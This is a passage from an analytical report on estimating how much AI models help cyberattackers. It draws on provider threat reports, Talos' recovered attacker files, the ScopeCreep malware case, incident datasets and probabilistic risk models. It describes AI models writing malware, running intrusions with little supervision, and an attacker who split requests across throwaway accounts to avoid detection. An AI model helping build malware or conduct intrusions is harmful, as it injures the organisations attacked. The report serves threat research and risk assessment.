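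The researchers summarised what each user had done, picked out the attack techniques in the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK they used. The median account had 16 techniques.

Users turned to Claude mostly for preparation. Of the 832 users, 574 (69 per cent) had help with developing capabilities, which ATT&CK places under Resource Development. Most of these, 560 users or 67.3 per cent of the whole sample, were writing malware. In the whole sample, 64.7 per cent wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 users (6.5 per cent) used Claude for lateral movement inside a network.

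#### How the researchers scored risk

Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the impact, whether observed or only possible. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them because they wanted a user who had built working malware to score highly even if nobody had found a victim.

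The choice between multiplying and adding scores matters for the freight company's attacker. Suppose an analyst gives the attacker 6 out of 10 for threat, 7 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because nobody has confirmed a break-in. Multiplying the scores gives zero, while adding them gives 13 out of 30, or about 43 out of 100. (The scores and equal weights are invented.) The sum is a sensible guide to which accounts deserve an investigator's attention, but as Guru and colleagues say, it is not the probability that the attack will work.

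The score doesn't measure uplift either, although the study sometimes calls it that. It includes a judgement of how much the model contributed, but the study doesn't compare these users with similar attackers who had no AI. An expert who had Claude write a dangerous program could score highly even if the expert would have written the same program unaided the following week.

#### The rise from 33 to 56 per cent

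The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work more easily.

That may well be true, but the figures could have other explanations. The researchers accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also selected accounts based on how much detail was available, so if Anthropic's investigators became more thorough during the year, the researchers would have had more harmful activity to score in later accounts. Claude also improved over the period, so the risk may really have grown even if the attackers didn't change.

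The mix of requests moved in the same direction. Observations of capability development fell by 12 per cent and phishing by 8.6 per cent. Searching for user accounts on a system rose by 8.9 per cent and automated removal of data by 6.2 per cent. Guru and colleagues took these two increases as signs that more attackers already had access to a network. The study's evidence of break-ins is weakest here, because some of these requests may have come from people who were still preparing, like the freight company's attacker with the document-copying program.

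The researchers don't say how many of the 832 users broke into anything. They report that GTG-1002, a state-backed spying campaign, scored the full 100 and had confirmed victims, but one case isn't enough to estimate a rate for the rest. In a selected group of banned users, 67.3 per cent had help with malware. That figure is not the share of attackers who use AI, and it can't be used to calculate the share of attacks that stopped at preparation.

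### What attackers' own files add

Programs such as Claude Code keep records of conversations on the user's machine. When an attacker leaves a machine or server exposed, a researcher may find those records next to the attacker's tools and stolen data. Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, collected many such files. They reveal what people asked for and sometimes what came of it:

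| User | What they wanted from the AI | What the files show about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding websites with traffic | A complete program, with little idea of how it worked | The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs; Talos describes no attack with them |
| French-speaking credential thief | Programs to find vulnerable servers and collect passwords and keys | Data from 54 targets |
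| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Server repairs and general programming | Up to 582 machines mining at once, and payments to the user |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester, perhaps partly authorised | Scans, test programs and a draft report | About 1.9 million password guesses and no successful login |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Free use of paid AI services, and video from live cameras without an account | Access to recordings, but a failed attempt to take over a server |

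The miner case has plenty of AI use and good evidence of success, but Talos found no conversation in which the AI created or deployed the mining tools. The AI may have done so in a session that Talos did not recover, but the files don't establish it. An assessor who knew only about the AI use and the success would probably connect the two.

Talos recovered none of the credential thief's conversations with the AI, but it had the thief's standing instructions to the AI, the resulting programs and the stolen data. From these it concluded that the AI had gathered public research on a known weakness and expanded published example code into a working system. The theft is confirmed and the link to the AI is plausible, but the method was not new. Talos can't tell how far the thief would have got with the published code alone.

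Talos rated the thief's programming as novice to intermediate, partly because the code contained mistakes. This inference is risky when an AI wrote much of the code, because some of the mistakes may be the model's. In another case, a man running a bulk-email system knew the email business well but could not program well, and he had the AI do nearly all the engineering. Talos judged that AI had significantly expanded what he could do, although the software had serious faults throughout the recorded period and the AI spent a substantial part of the sessions repairing problems its own changes had caused.

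Across its cases, Talos found that skill largely determined how much people got from AI. Beginners could produce malicious tools that worked but had trouble improving or repairing them, while experienced users built far more effective systems. Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical skill and the other parts of their risk score, but that score measures how worrying the use was, while Talos looked at whether the results were any good. Both findings can be true because a beginner can ask for something very dangerous and get a poor version of it.

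Talos' sample has its own bias because it consists of people who left their files where somebody could find them. Careful attackers are presumably rarer in it than among attackers in general.

### Anthropic and Google in September 2026

The main issue in Anthropic's September 2026 report is also how much skill still matters. Anthropic writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-funded state operations and individuals. Anthropic defines uplift much as Vaccaro and colleagues do, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

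The French-speaking activist, working alone, got into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine for stolen personal data, filling it with tens of millions of records. Attackers whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says that campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators even a year earlier.

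The evidence for scale and speed is good, because Anthropic could watch much of the work. The comparison with a year earlier depends on a judgement about the baseline, which is plausible because a single person can't normally run intrusions, write custom software and process stolen data at that volume. But it doesn't follow that these people lacked skill. One member of the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic's heading for this part, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", is stronger than such a case can support, and the beginners Talos described, whose tools only half worked, are evidence against it.

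Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases. Such cases can prove that one person with AI is able to do these things, but not how many people do them or what happens when an average attacker signs up for Claude.

Google reached a more restrained view the same month. Its threat report for the third quarter of 2026 describes attackers' use of AI as maturing gradually and reports no fully autonomous pipelines in real attacks.

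Anthropic and Google disagree less than their summaries suggest. Anthropic describes agents that carried out reconnaissance, break-ins and theft for hours or days with little supervision, but says people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Someone who uses "fully autonomous" only for attacks without any human decisions could accept all of Anthropic's cases and still agree with Google. Anthropic also says that autonomy and harm are separate, and that a person directed every step of several of its most serious cases. The absence of fully autonomous attacks is therefore poor evidence that uplift is small.

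An August 2026 attack on Taiwan's government may be an exception to Google's finding. Tom's Hardware calls it, in passing, the first cyberattack that was autonomous from beginning to end, and attributes it to hackers linked to China. The article gives no details to support that description, so it is not enough to overturn Google's finding.

Anthropic and Google differ on the pace of change, and "gradual maturation" is hard to reconcile with a "collapsed" gap in the same year. This may be partly because Anthropic was describing its most remarkable cases and Google was describing a general trend. Each company also knows most about the attackers who use its own services, and attackers who want an agent to run an intrusion may prefer some services to others. Without a common sample, readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

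One of Google's own cases is closer to the freight company's. An espionage group used AI to try to build a framework, meaning software to tie separate steps of an operation together, but got no further than the attempt. This shows that the group used AI during preparation and wanted to do more. It would be a mistake to report that the group had built an AI attack system, or to conclude from the unfinished framework that the model was no help. A group can stop for many reasons, including losing its account or moving the work to another model.

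## What the lack of a confirmed break-in shows

The assessor of the freight company's case now has the provider's report and a reply from the company's security team, which found nothing odd. So far, this evidence shows only what people have looked for and found, not what the attacker did. Several quite different sequences of events would have left the same evidence.

The attacker may never have tried to get in, or may have tried and failed. The provider may have banned the account before the attacker was ready. Or the attacker may have got in unnoticed. In other cases a victim knows about a break-in, but nobody has connected it to the banned AI account.

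### Telling the explanations apart

| What happened | Evidence that would support it | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker never tried | No scans or login attempts in logs that cover the right weeks; tools that the attacker never ran | Victim, or a researcher who recovers the attacker's files |
| The attacker tried and failed | Blocked logins in the victim's logs; error messages that the attacker pasted into the model | Victim and provider |
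| Somebody stopped the attacker early | A ban, takedown or arrest before the first victim, and no activity afterwards | Provider, hosting company or police |
| The attacker got in unnoticed | Stolen data for sale; a list of victims on the attacker's server | Researchers and police |
| The attacker got in, but nobody made the link to the AI account | A server address or piece of code that appears in both the conversations and the victim's evidence | Provider and victim, if they compare records |

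The freight company can't tell whether the attacker failed, succeeded or never tried, because its logs go back only thirty days and the conversations are two months old. The ban doesn't show that the provider stopped the attack either, because the attacker could have continued with another model.

Researchers sometimes find successful break-ins that had gone undetected. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, Reuters, October 2026) describes how a researcher, Snorre Fagerland, found about two dozen exposed copies of an AI platform that criminals were using. Through one of them, he watched a Chinese-speaking hacker's agents try to enter more than 1,200 websites and get into more than 100. Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's activity and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged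 incidents, while other victims did not reply. Some victims may have already noticed an intruder, but connecting the break-ins to one person and their AI agents required seeing the hacker's own set-up.

Finding evidence that an attacker used AI can also depend on luck. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man who ran his AI tools on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed the intrusion and gave the man's entire working folder to OALABS, a group of malware researchers the owner happened to know. The folder held more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, which OALABS used to connect the agents to break-ins at 14 or more companies. The man relied on publicly documented flaws, so a victim with only its own logs would probably have seen an ordinary intrusion.

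An investigator who finds an AI agent on a compromised machine should keep the agent's records. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* lists session histories, prompts, tool-use logs and agent-generated scripts among the files that can help reconstruct an attack.

### How much silence should change a belief

The lack of a confirmed break-in is some evidence that none happened. How strong it is depends on how likely investigators would have been to confirm a real one. Bayes' rule combines that likelihood with what the assessor believed beforehand:

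P(B | N) = P(N | B) × P(B) ÷ [P(N | B) × P(B) + P(N | not B) × P(not B)]

Here B means that a break-in happened, and N means that nobody has confirmed one. The terms are:

- P(B) is the chance of a break-in before the assessor takes the lack of confirmation into account. Suppose it is 30 per cent.
- P(not B) is the chance that there was no break-in, so it is 70 per cent.
- P(N | B) is the chance that nobody confirms a break-in that did happen. If investigators would confirm a real one 40 per cent of the time, this is 60 per cent.
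- P(N | not B) is the chance that nobody confirms a break-in when there was none. This is 100 per cent if investigators never report a break-in that didn't happen.
- P(B | N) is the answer, the chance of a break-in given that nobody has confirmed one.

With these numbers:

P(B | N) = (0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.7) = 0.18 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 20 per cent

Suppose attackers broke in during 30 of 100 similar cases, and investigators confirmed 12 of those break-ins. That leaves 88 cases without a confirmed break-in, including 18 where the attacker got in.

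If investigators would confirm a real break-in 90 per cent of the time, they miss only 3 of the 30. The chance then falls to 3 in 73, or about 4 per cent. The same silence is weak evidence in one situation and strong evidence in the other:

| Chance of a break-in beforehand | Afterwards, if investigators confirm 5% of real ones | If they confirm 40% | If they confirm 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
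| 30% | 29% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 59% | 47% | 13% |

Nobody publishes a confirmation rate for cases like the freight company's, so the assessor has to estimate one from the steps that confirmation requires. Somebody has to look, the traces have to still exist, and the person looking has to recognise them. Suppose that, if a break-in happened, there is a 25 per cent chance that the company's remaining logs contain traces of it and a 60 per cent chance that its team would spot those traces. The confirmation rate is then 15 per cent, and the clean search lowers a 30 per cent chance of a break-in only to about 27 per cent. If the company had kept a year of logs, the same reply from the same team would be much stronger evidence against a break-in.

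The rate also depends on what the attacker wants. A gang that locks files for ransom has to tell the victim, so several months without a demand are good evidence that the gang didn't succeed. Silence is weaker evidence against a spy who copies documents, because the spy wants to stay unnoticed. The lack of a confirmed break-in is also weaker evidence if the provider banned the account recently, since an investigation may take months.

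The starting figure is harder to justify. It has to include the chance that the attacker tried at all, and most sources leave out failed attempts. The campaign that Fagerland watched is an exception, and about one attempt in twelve succeeded there. But those agents tried websites by the hundred, so their success rate is a poor guide to an attacker who spends two weeks on one company. An assessor who can't defend a single starting figure can run the calculation with a low one and a high one and see whether the conclusion changes.

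The result is only the chance of a break-in, and AI may have given uplift even in an attack that failed.

### Why a confirmed break-in leaves uplift open

A confirmed break-in would not by itself show that AI helped the attacker. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes an attacker who used both AI agents and conventional methods. The AI-led attacks failed because they couldn't get past authentication, but the attacker took data through manual attacks, apparently without help from the AI.

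According to the summary, the AI still lowered the barrier to attack and led to harm "directly and indirectly". That could be true if the agents' work helped with the manual attacks, but the failure of the AI-led attacks isn't evidence for it. Even the comparison between the two methods is weak if the attacker used them on different targets.

Experts can also agree that break-ins happened but disagree about whether AI gave attackers uplift. In an Ars Technica article held by the AI Incident Database, researchers accept that AI shortens tasks such as analysing logs, but many compare it to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that has been around for decades and, in their view, never made hackers much more capable. If an attacker could have entered the same system with Metasploit, a confirmed break-in doesn't show that AI made the difference.

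The campaign against 1,200 websites is better evidence of uplift because there is a record of the work as well as the result. A successful intrusion typically took the agents around 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours of probing. A person working 40 hours a week would need more than a year for that, and the hacker's agents had begun less than a month before the article appeared. A skilled person might need far fewer than 23 hours per site, but one person probably could not have attempted so many sites without some automation. Fagerland put the cost at roughly $50 per successful break-in.

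The record doesn't show how well the hacker would have done against any single site. The hacker's instructions were short but outlined preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge. So there is good evidence that AI increased the number of attacks, but much less evidence about the chance that each one worked.

### ScopeCreep and the missing outcome

In June 2025 OpenAI reported on a Russian-speaking malware developer in a case it called ScopeCreep. The developer published a malicious copy of a tool that draws a crosshair on the screen in video games. Anyone who ran the copy would start a program that downloaded more malicious files. The malware could then gain higher permissions, stay on the computer, steal passwords and alert the developer to each new victim.

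The developer used ChatGPT to build the malware a piece at a time, using each account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoning it and opening another. ChatGPT helped with faulty network code, the server that controlled infected computers, changing antivirus settings, and the alerts about new victims. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the error and the code into the chat. OpenAI noted in its original report that this let its investigators see the developer's tools and live servers.

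OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the hosting company to take down the malicious copy. It said the operation was caught "in what looked like its early stages" and called the malware's capabilities "not particularly novel".

Early disruption explains the missing outcome in this case best, though not perfectly. The developer had already put the malware where people could download it, so the explanation that the attacker never tried is wrong. OpenAI also thought the malware was probably active in the wild, because some samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. Those samples could have come from a victim, a researcher, or the developer testing whether antivirus programs caught the malware. OpenAI saw no sign of widespread distribution, but a few computers may have been infected without being counted.

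Because the takedown limited how far the malware spread, the number of infected computers can't be used to measure how much ChatGPT helped. Suppose the malware would have infected 500 computers without the takedown, and a version the developer wrote without ChatGPT would have infected 200. ChatGPT's help would then have added 300 infections. After the takedown, investigators might find only five infected computers, and they would find about the same number if ChatGPT hadn't helped at all. The low count is evidence that the takedown worked, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT's help was small.

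OpenAI judged that the developer used its models "in an attempt to speed up" the work. This doesn't establish that the developer saved any time, and OpenAI did not estimate how long the malware would have taken otherwise. Using ChatGPT also exposed the operation, as OpenAI pointed out. The help quite possibly made the malware better but left the developer worse off, because someone writing the same code alone would not have shown it to OpenAI. A developer with a downloadable model could have had similar help without that risk, so it would be a mistake to count on the exposure next time.

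Cases like this are probably common in providers' reports, because providers write about the accounts they catch and try to catch them early. An attacker who avoids detection and breaks into a company is more likely to appear in someone else's report, as a break-in with no known link to AI. Provider reports will therefore tend to underrepresent successful attacks, even if every report is accurate.

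### What counts of incidents can and can't settle

If single cases are missing their outcomes, it seems natural to collect many of them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online dataset, had 289 entries on 17 November 2026. Each is an operation since January 2023 in which a published source states or credibly suspects that attackers used AI. The dataset grades the evidence:

| Grade | Entries | What it requires |
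|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

These grades cover whether the attacker used AI, not whether the attacker got in or whether the AI helped. The 146 entries graded as confirmed should therefore not be read as 146 attacks made possible by AI. They include an attempt to deceive the password company LastPass with a cloned voice, and the five state-linked groups from OpenAI's February 2024 report. OpenAI described those groups' use of GPT-4 as limited and incremental.

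Only 57 of the entries have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. A single publisher can be right, particularly a provider that can read the conversations, but nobody else has published a check of most entries.

The number of entries in the dataset rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. Attackers very probably did use AI more, but the count would also rise if people noticed and published a larger share of attacks. If 1,000 AI-assisted attacks happened in each of 2024 and 2025, and the published share rose from 2.7 to 8 per cent, the dataset would contain the same 27 and 80 entries. Its compilers warn that it counts published reports and that they will have missed some attacks and got others wrong.

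The share of entries in which AI did some of the attack work itself also rose, from 13 of 80 for 2025 to 79 of 177 for 2026. This fits with what capable agents can now do, though part of the rise may be because providers have a better view of agents' work.

People can quote very different figures from the same archive, depending on the point they want to make. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports on another archive, in which the makers of a commercial AI product published 354 security cases involving AI agents. Only 127 had confirmed harm, and 51 involved agents used as weapons. The total also included 85 items of research and 70 about policy.

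Voluntary reporting adds its own bias. MIT warns of this bias in its analysis of the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public and experts. Companies may also keep quiet to protect their reputation, and journalists are more likely to write about an attack if it involves AI.

#### Why trends don't identify the cause

Figures on attacks in general avoid having to decide which ones used AI, but they can't show what AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues considered such figures in the second *International AI Safety Report*, including a security firm's finding that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7 per cent. They judged AI's contribution to the growth in data and password theft to be limited and probably secondary to other causes, although they thought some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI.

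They left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. A rise in recorded attacks could mean that AI helped attackers, that defenders got better at detecting attacks, or that something unrelated changed. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many attacks would have happened without AI, which is the baseline problem on a larger scale.

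#### The paper that declined to answer

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to determine how many of the financial firms that have at least 1,000 employees and face AI-enabled attacks suffer a data breach as a result each year. They wanted to compare the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025, and to separate growth in harm from growth in the number of attacks.

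Mengesha and colleagues found one matching entry in the AI Incident Database for the earlier year and two for the later one. They also checked the annual breach reports of the telecoms company Verizon, where recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms of unknown size, and the mix of contributors to Verizon's reports changes every year, so they couldn't tell whether breaches at large firms had gone up or down.

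Breaches also made up about 87 per cent of the recorded incidents at large firms in the earlier year and 96 per cent in the later one. Banks probably deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators when they have lost data, so these figures don't show that nearly every attack on a large bank succeeds. Provider reports have the opposite bias, because preparation is easy to see and successes are missed. Neither source gives the share of attacks that succeed, and combining them wouldn't produce it.

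No source separated the breaches by how much AI the attackers had used. Mengesha and colleagues counted any AI use and assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve some. If that is right, almost no similar attacks without AI remain for comparison. They labeled the question "unclassifiable" and treated that as a finding because it shows which data are missing. They suggest that government authorities may be able to do better, because financial firms report incidents to them directly.

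### Two opposite errors

People who take the lack of a confirmed break-in as a sign of safety treat missing data as if someone had looked and found nothing. Mengesha and colleagues list this among the basic problems with raw incident counts. In the freight company example, the mistake would be closing the case because thirty days of logs were clean, even though those logs could hardly have contained the evidence. Readers of a provider's report can easily make this mistake because they may not notice that nobody asked the victim.

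By Bayes' rule, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a break-in happened, provided the search could have found one. Some analysts instead treat undetected success as impossible to refute, because they can attribute every clean search to the attacker's skill. Suppose the chance of a break-in starts at 30 per cent, and three independent searches would each have found a real one 40 per cent of the time. If all three find nothing, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Searches by three teams reading the same thirty days of logs are not independent, and count as little more than one search.

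Analysts can avoid both errors by saying in advance what traces a break-in would leave and who could find them. Reuters could check Fagerland's account because the hacker's activity pointed to particular websites, whose owners could confirm or dispute it. The claim that "sophisticated attackers are probably already inside" can't be checked this way because it doesn't identify particular targets.

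When the only evidence comes from the provider, the bigger danger is usually assuming that no break-in happened because none was confirmed, since break-ins are so rarely confirmed. That changes once investigators have properly searched complete logs. The freight company could still ask its remote-access supplier for older connection records and compare them with the server addresses from the banned account. If those records cover the right weeks and contain no match, anyone who still believes there was a break-in should be less confident than before and should be able to explain how else the attacker might have got in.

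## Estimating how preparatory help changes the chance of success

Even if nobody ever learns whether the attacker broke into the freight company, an assessor can still estimate how much the AI's help improved the attacker's chances. The simplest way is to split the attack into stages, estimate the chance of success at each, and calculate how the overall chance changes when AI improves the odds at one stage. Most of the numbers will be guesses, but writing them down shows which guess the conclusion depends on.

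### Multiplying the stages

Suppose an attack has four stages and fails unless all four succeed. The chance that the whole attack works is then:

P(success) = P(preparation) × P(break-in) × P(movement) × P(objective)

Each term is the chance of getting through that stage for an attacker who has got through the earlier ones. Movement means getting from the first machine to the ones that matter, and the objective here is to copy the company's documents. The figures below are invented and describe a beginner:

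| Stage | Without AI | With AI help on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Break-in | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Movement inside the network | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Objective | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole attack | 2% | 3.6% |

AI makes this attacker 1.8 times as likely to succeed, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Someone who looked at preparation alone would see a rise of 40 points and probably expect a much larger effect. Only 4 per cent of well-prepared attacks get through the other three stages, so even perfect preparation could not raise the overall chance of success above 4 per cent.

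If an expert's preparation already succeeds 98 per cent of the time, perfect help could raise that to 100 per cent, multiplying the expert's overall chance of success by at most about 1.02. If the expert gets through the later stages 20 per cent of the time, the overall chance rises from 19.6 to 20 per cent.

The document-copying program that the freight company's attacker got belongs in the objective row. If the program raises the chance of reaching the objective from 0.5 to 0.7, the overall chance of success rises from 3.6 per cent to about 5 per cent.

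### Adding the number of attempts

AI may also save the beginner time. Suppose the beginner made 10 attempts a year without AI and makes 50 with it:

Without AI: 10 × 2% = 0.2 expected successes a year

With AI: 50 × 3.6% = 1.8 expected successes a year

That is a ninefold rise, because there are five times as many attempts and better preparation makes each one 1.8 times as likely to succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year rises from 18 to 84 per cent. Yet more than 96 per cent of the attempts still fail, so a threat report about any one of them would most likely describe a failed attempt.

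An assessor also has to decide what counts as an attempt. In the example, an attempt begins with preparation. Murray and colleagues, in their ransomware calculation, count an attempt only once the attacker launches an exploit at a particular target. Counted their way, the beginner makes 5 attempts a year without AI and 45 with it, and 4 per cent succeed in both cases. The expected successes are still 0.2 and 1.8, but the ninefold rise now comes entirely from more attempts. Either method works, but multiplying the 45 launched attempts by 3.6 per cent would subtract the failures of preparation twice.

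#### Checking the assumed number

Most of the increase in this example comes from the jump from 10 attempts to 50, so that jump needs evidence. The provider can count how many targets the user asked about and how long each one took. The freight company's attacker spent two weeks on a single company. At that pace, one person working on one target at a time can attempt 26 a year, which gives about 0.9 expected successes, less than five times the original figure.

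Several observations would support a higher number:

- The user researches many companies in the same week.
- The user adapts one tool to new targets with only small changes.
- Several companies find login attempts from the same server in their logs.

Long gaps between targets would weaken the assumption that attackers use the time AI saves them to attack more often. So would signs that they are waiting for something AI doesn't speed up, such as a victim's payment or a busy accomplice. Attackers may also choose not to use all the time they save. When Murray and colleagues asked security experts about ransomware gangs, some expected AI to take over much of the slow technical work, while others doubted that gangs would want to attack so much more often and draw attention to themselves.

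Even the number of attempts without AI is hard to establish. Murray and colleagues estimated it in three ways for a gang of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies:

| Method | Reasoning | Attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Working capacity | An average attempt takes about five person-days, and six members work on attacks; the result is halved because no gang is perfectly efficient | 150 |
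| Past successes | Three or four successful attacks per member per year, at a 10% success rate | 350 |
| Income | One ransom a month, if 10% of attacks work and 30% of those victims pay | 400 |

They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. The methods agree less than they seem to, because the estimates from past successes and income both assume a 10 per cent success rate. If the true rate were 5 per cent, both would double, to 700 and 800. Published counts of attempts are little help. One worldwide ransomware count would have implied about 160,000 attempts a year for each attacker, perhaps because it included every scan or phishing email.

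### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage is sound as long as each one assumes success at the stages before it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) makes this point while trying to put different AI companies' danger thresholds on a common scale of expected harm. The usual mistake is to account for better preparation without updating the probabilities for later stages.

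Better research may also lead the beginner to an easier way in. If it raises the chance of a break-in from 0.2 to 0.3, the overall chance of success becomes 5.4 per cent, which is 2.7 times the original instead of 1.8. Better research could help the expert too, even though AI can hardly make the expert's preparation more likely to succeed. If it raised the expert's chance of a break-in from 0.4 to 0.5, the overall chance would rise by a quarter.

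Multiplying average success rates across different kinds of attackers causes a related error. Suppose half of a group are skilled and pass each of two stages 90 per cent of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10 per cent of the time. The average at each stage is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent chance of passing both. The true figure is 41 per cent, because most of those who reach the second stage are skilled. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber calculation ignores correlation between stages.

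#### Other ways in

An attacker who fails with one method can often try another. For a break-in by either phishing or a software flaw, Anterola and colleagues use this formula:

P(break-in) = 1 − (1 − P(phishing)) × (1 − P(software flaw))

In the example, phishing works 12 per cent of the time and exploiting the software flaw works 9 per cent of the time, so the chance of a break-in is about 20 per cent. If the freight company fixes every flaw, that chance falls to 12 per cent, and the AI-assisted attacker's overall chance falls from 3.6 to about 2.2 per cent. Similarly, an AI model that refuses to write exploits but helps with phishing emails closes off only one way in.

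The formula applies when an attacker can try both methods and their results are independent. If an alert security team tends to stop both, the true chance is lower than 20 per cent. Murray and colleagues separately consider attackers who can try only one method, because a second option helps those attackers only if they pick the better one.

#### Defenders respond

The ninefold rise also depends on the fiftieth attempt being as likely to work as the first. If security products start detecting the beginner's tools after 20 attempts, and this halves the success rate of the remaining 30, the expected successes fall from 1.8 to about 1.3, roughly six times the figure without AI. An attacker who uses AI to keep rebuilding the tools might avoid this drop, so the assessor should look for evidence of rebuilding before assuming a constant success rate.

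Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their calculations because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues also set AI's benefit to defenders at zero, then tested how much this assumption affected their results. In their illustrative estimate, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview causes about $68 billion a year in extra harm, nearly three-quarters of it from phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware. If defenders' use of AI prevented half of the harm from those three sources, the total would fall to about $43 billion. Since the researchers chose most of the inputs, the size of the drop is more informative than either total.

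### Google DeepMind's search for costly stages

The time, money and skill that a stage of an attack requires are often easier to estimate than its chance of success. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate these requirements in their framework for Google DeepMind. They expect AI to matter most where it makes slow, expensive or highly skilled work much faster, cheaper or easier, because these requirements have kept many people from attempting advanced attacks.

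Their method is to choose a set of typical attacks, find the stages in each that take a lot of resources, test AI models on those stages and estimate how much AI reduces the resources needed. To choose the attacks, they used Google's records of AI misuse and of real intrusions, and considered how common each type was, how much damage it did and how much AI might help with it. They chose seven types, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws.

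The misuse records show where attackers ask for help, but not which stages take a lot of work or money. To estimate this, Rodriguez and colleagues studied 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI. Each expert covered two attacks, and for every attack a second expert checked the estimates or made separate ones.

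The researchers define a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources. Building the malware and other tools took the largest share on average, 36 per cent, followed by reconnaissance at 19 per cent. Exploitation, the stage where attackers break in, took only about 10 per cent. In these attacks, more than half the resources therefore went into preparatory work, which is where threat reports most often describe AI helping.

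This can be consistent with the decision by Murray and colleagues to treat preparation as nearly certain to succeed, because a stage can be expensive and still succeed almost every time for a group that can pay for it. In that case, cheaper preparation mostly leads to more attempts and brings in newcomers who couldn't afford any before. It barely changes the chance that an established group's next attack will work, unless the preparation also gets better.

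Each stage's share of an attacker's resources also gives a rough check on the assumed number of attempts. If preparation takes 55 per cent of those resources and AI eliminates that share, the attacker can make about 2.2 times as many attempts with the same resources. If AI halves the resources needed for preparation, the attacker can make about 1.4 times as many. Both are far below the assumed fivefold increase, from 10 attempts to 50. For that, AI would have to cut the total resources needed per attempt by 80 per cent, so it would have to reduce what the later stages require too.

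This check is too strict for some criminals because the experts estimated the cost of famous attacks, which often needed purpose-built tools. An ordinary gang can write a program once and use it against hundreds of companies, so the cost of adapting it to each new target matters more than the cost of writing it.

The framework's AI test results are out of date, but the experts estimated what the attacks would cost without AI, so their estimates don't depend on which model is current. Those estimates are the judgements of only ten people, all from one company.

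### The quantitative risk models

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack, with and without AI. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to the best-resourced state espionage units. For each kind of attack, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Volume uplift compares the total number of attempts in a year with and without AI.

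For the ransomware gangs above, the estimate without AI was about 10 gangs making 200 attempts each a year, or 2,000 attempts in total. If AI led to 15 gangs making 300 attempts each (invented figures), the total would be 4,500 and the volume uplift would be 4,500 ÷ 2,000 = 2.25.

#### How they got the estimates

The researchers first estimated each quantity without AI from police, government and security-industry figures, and had an expert review the result. To link what an AI model can do in a test to what it does for a criminal, they used tasks from two test sets, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked experts how many attempts a gang would make, or how often it would get in, if an AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

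The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. This took so much time that the researchers did it for only one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. For the rest, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

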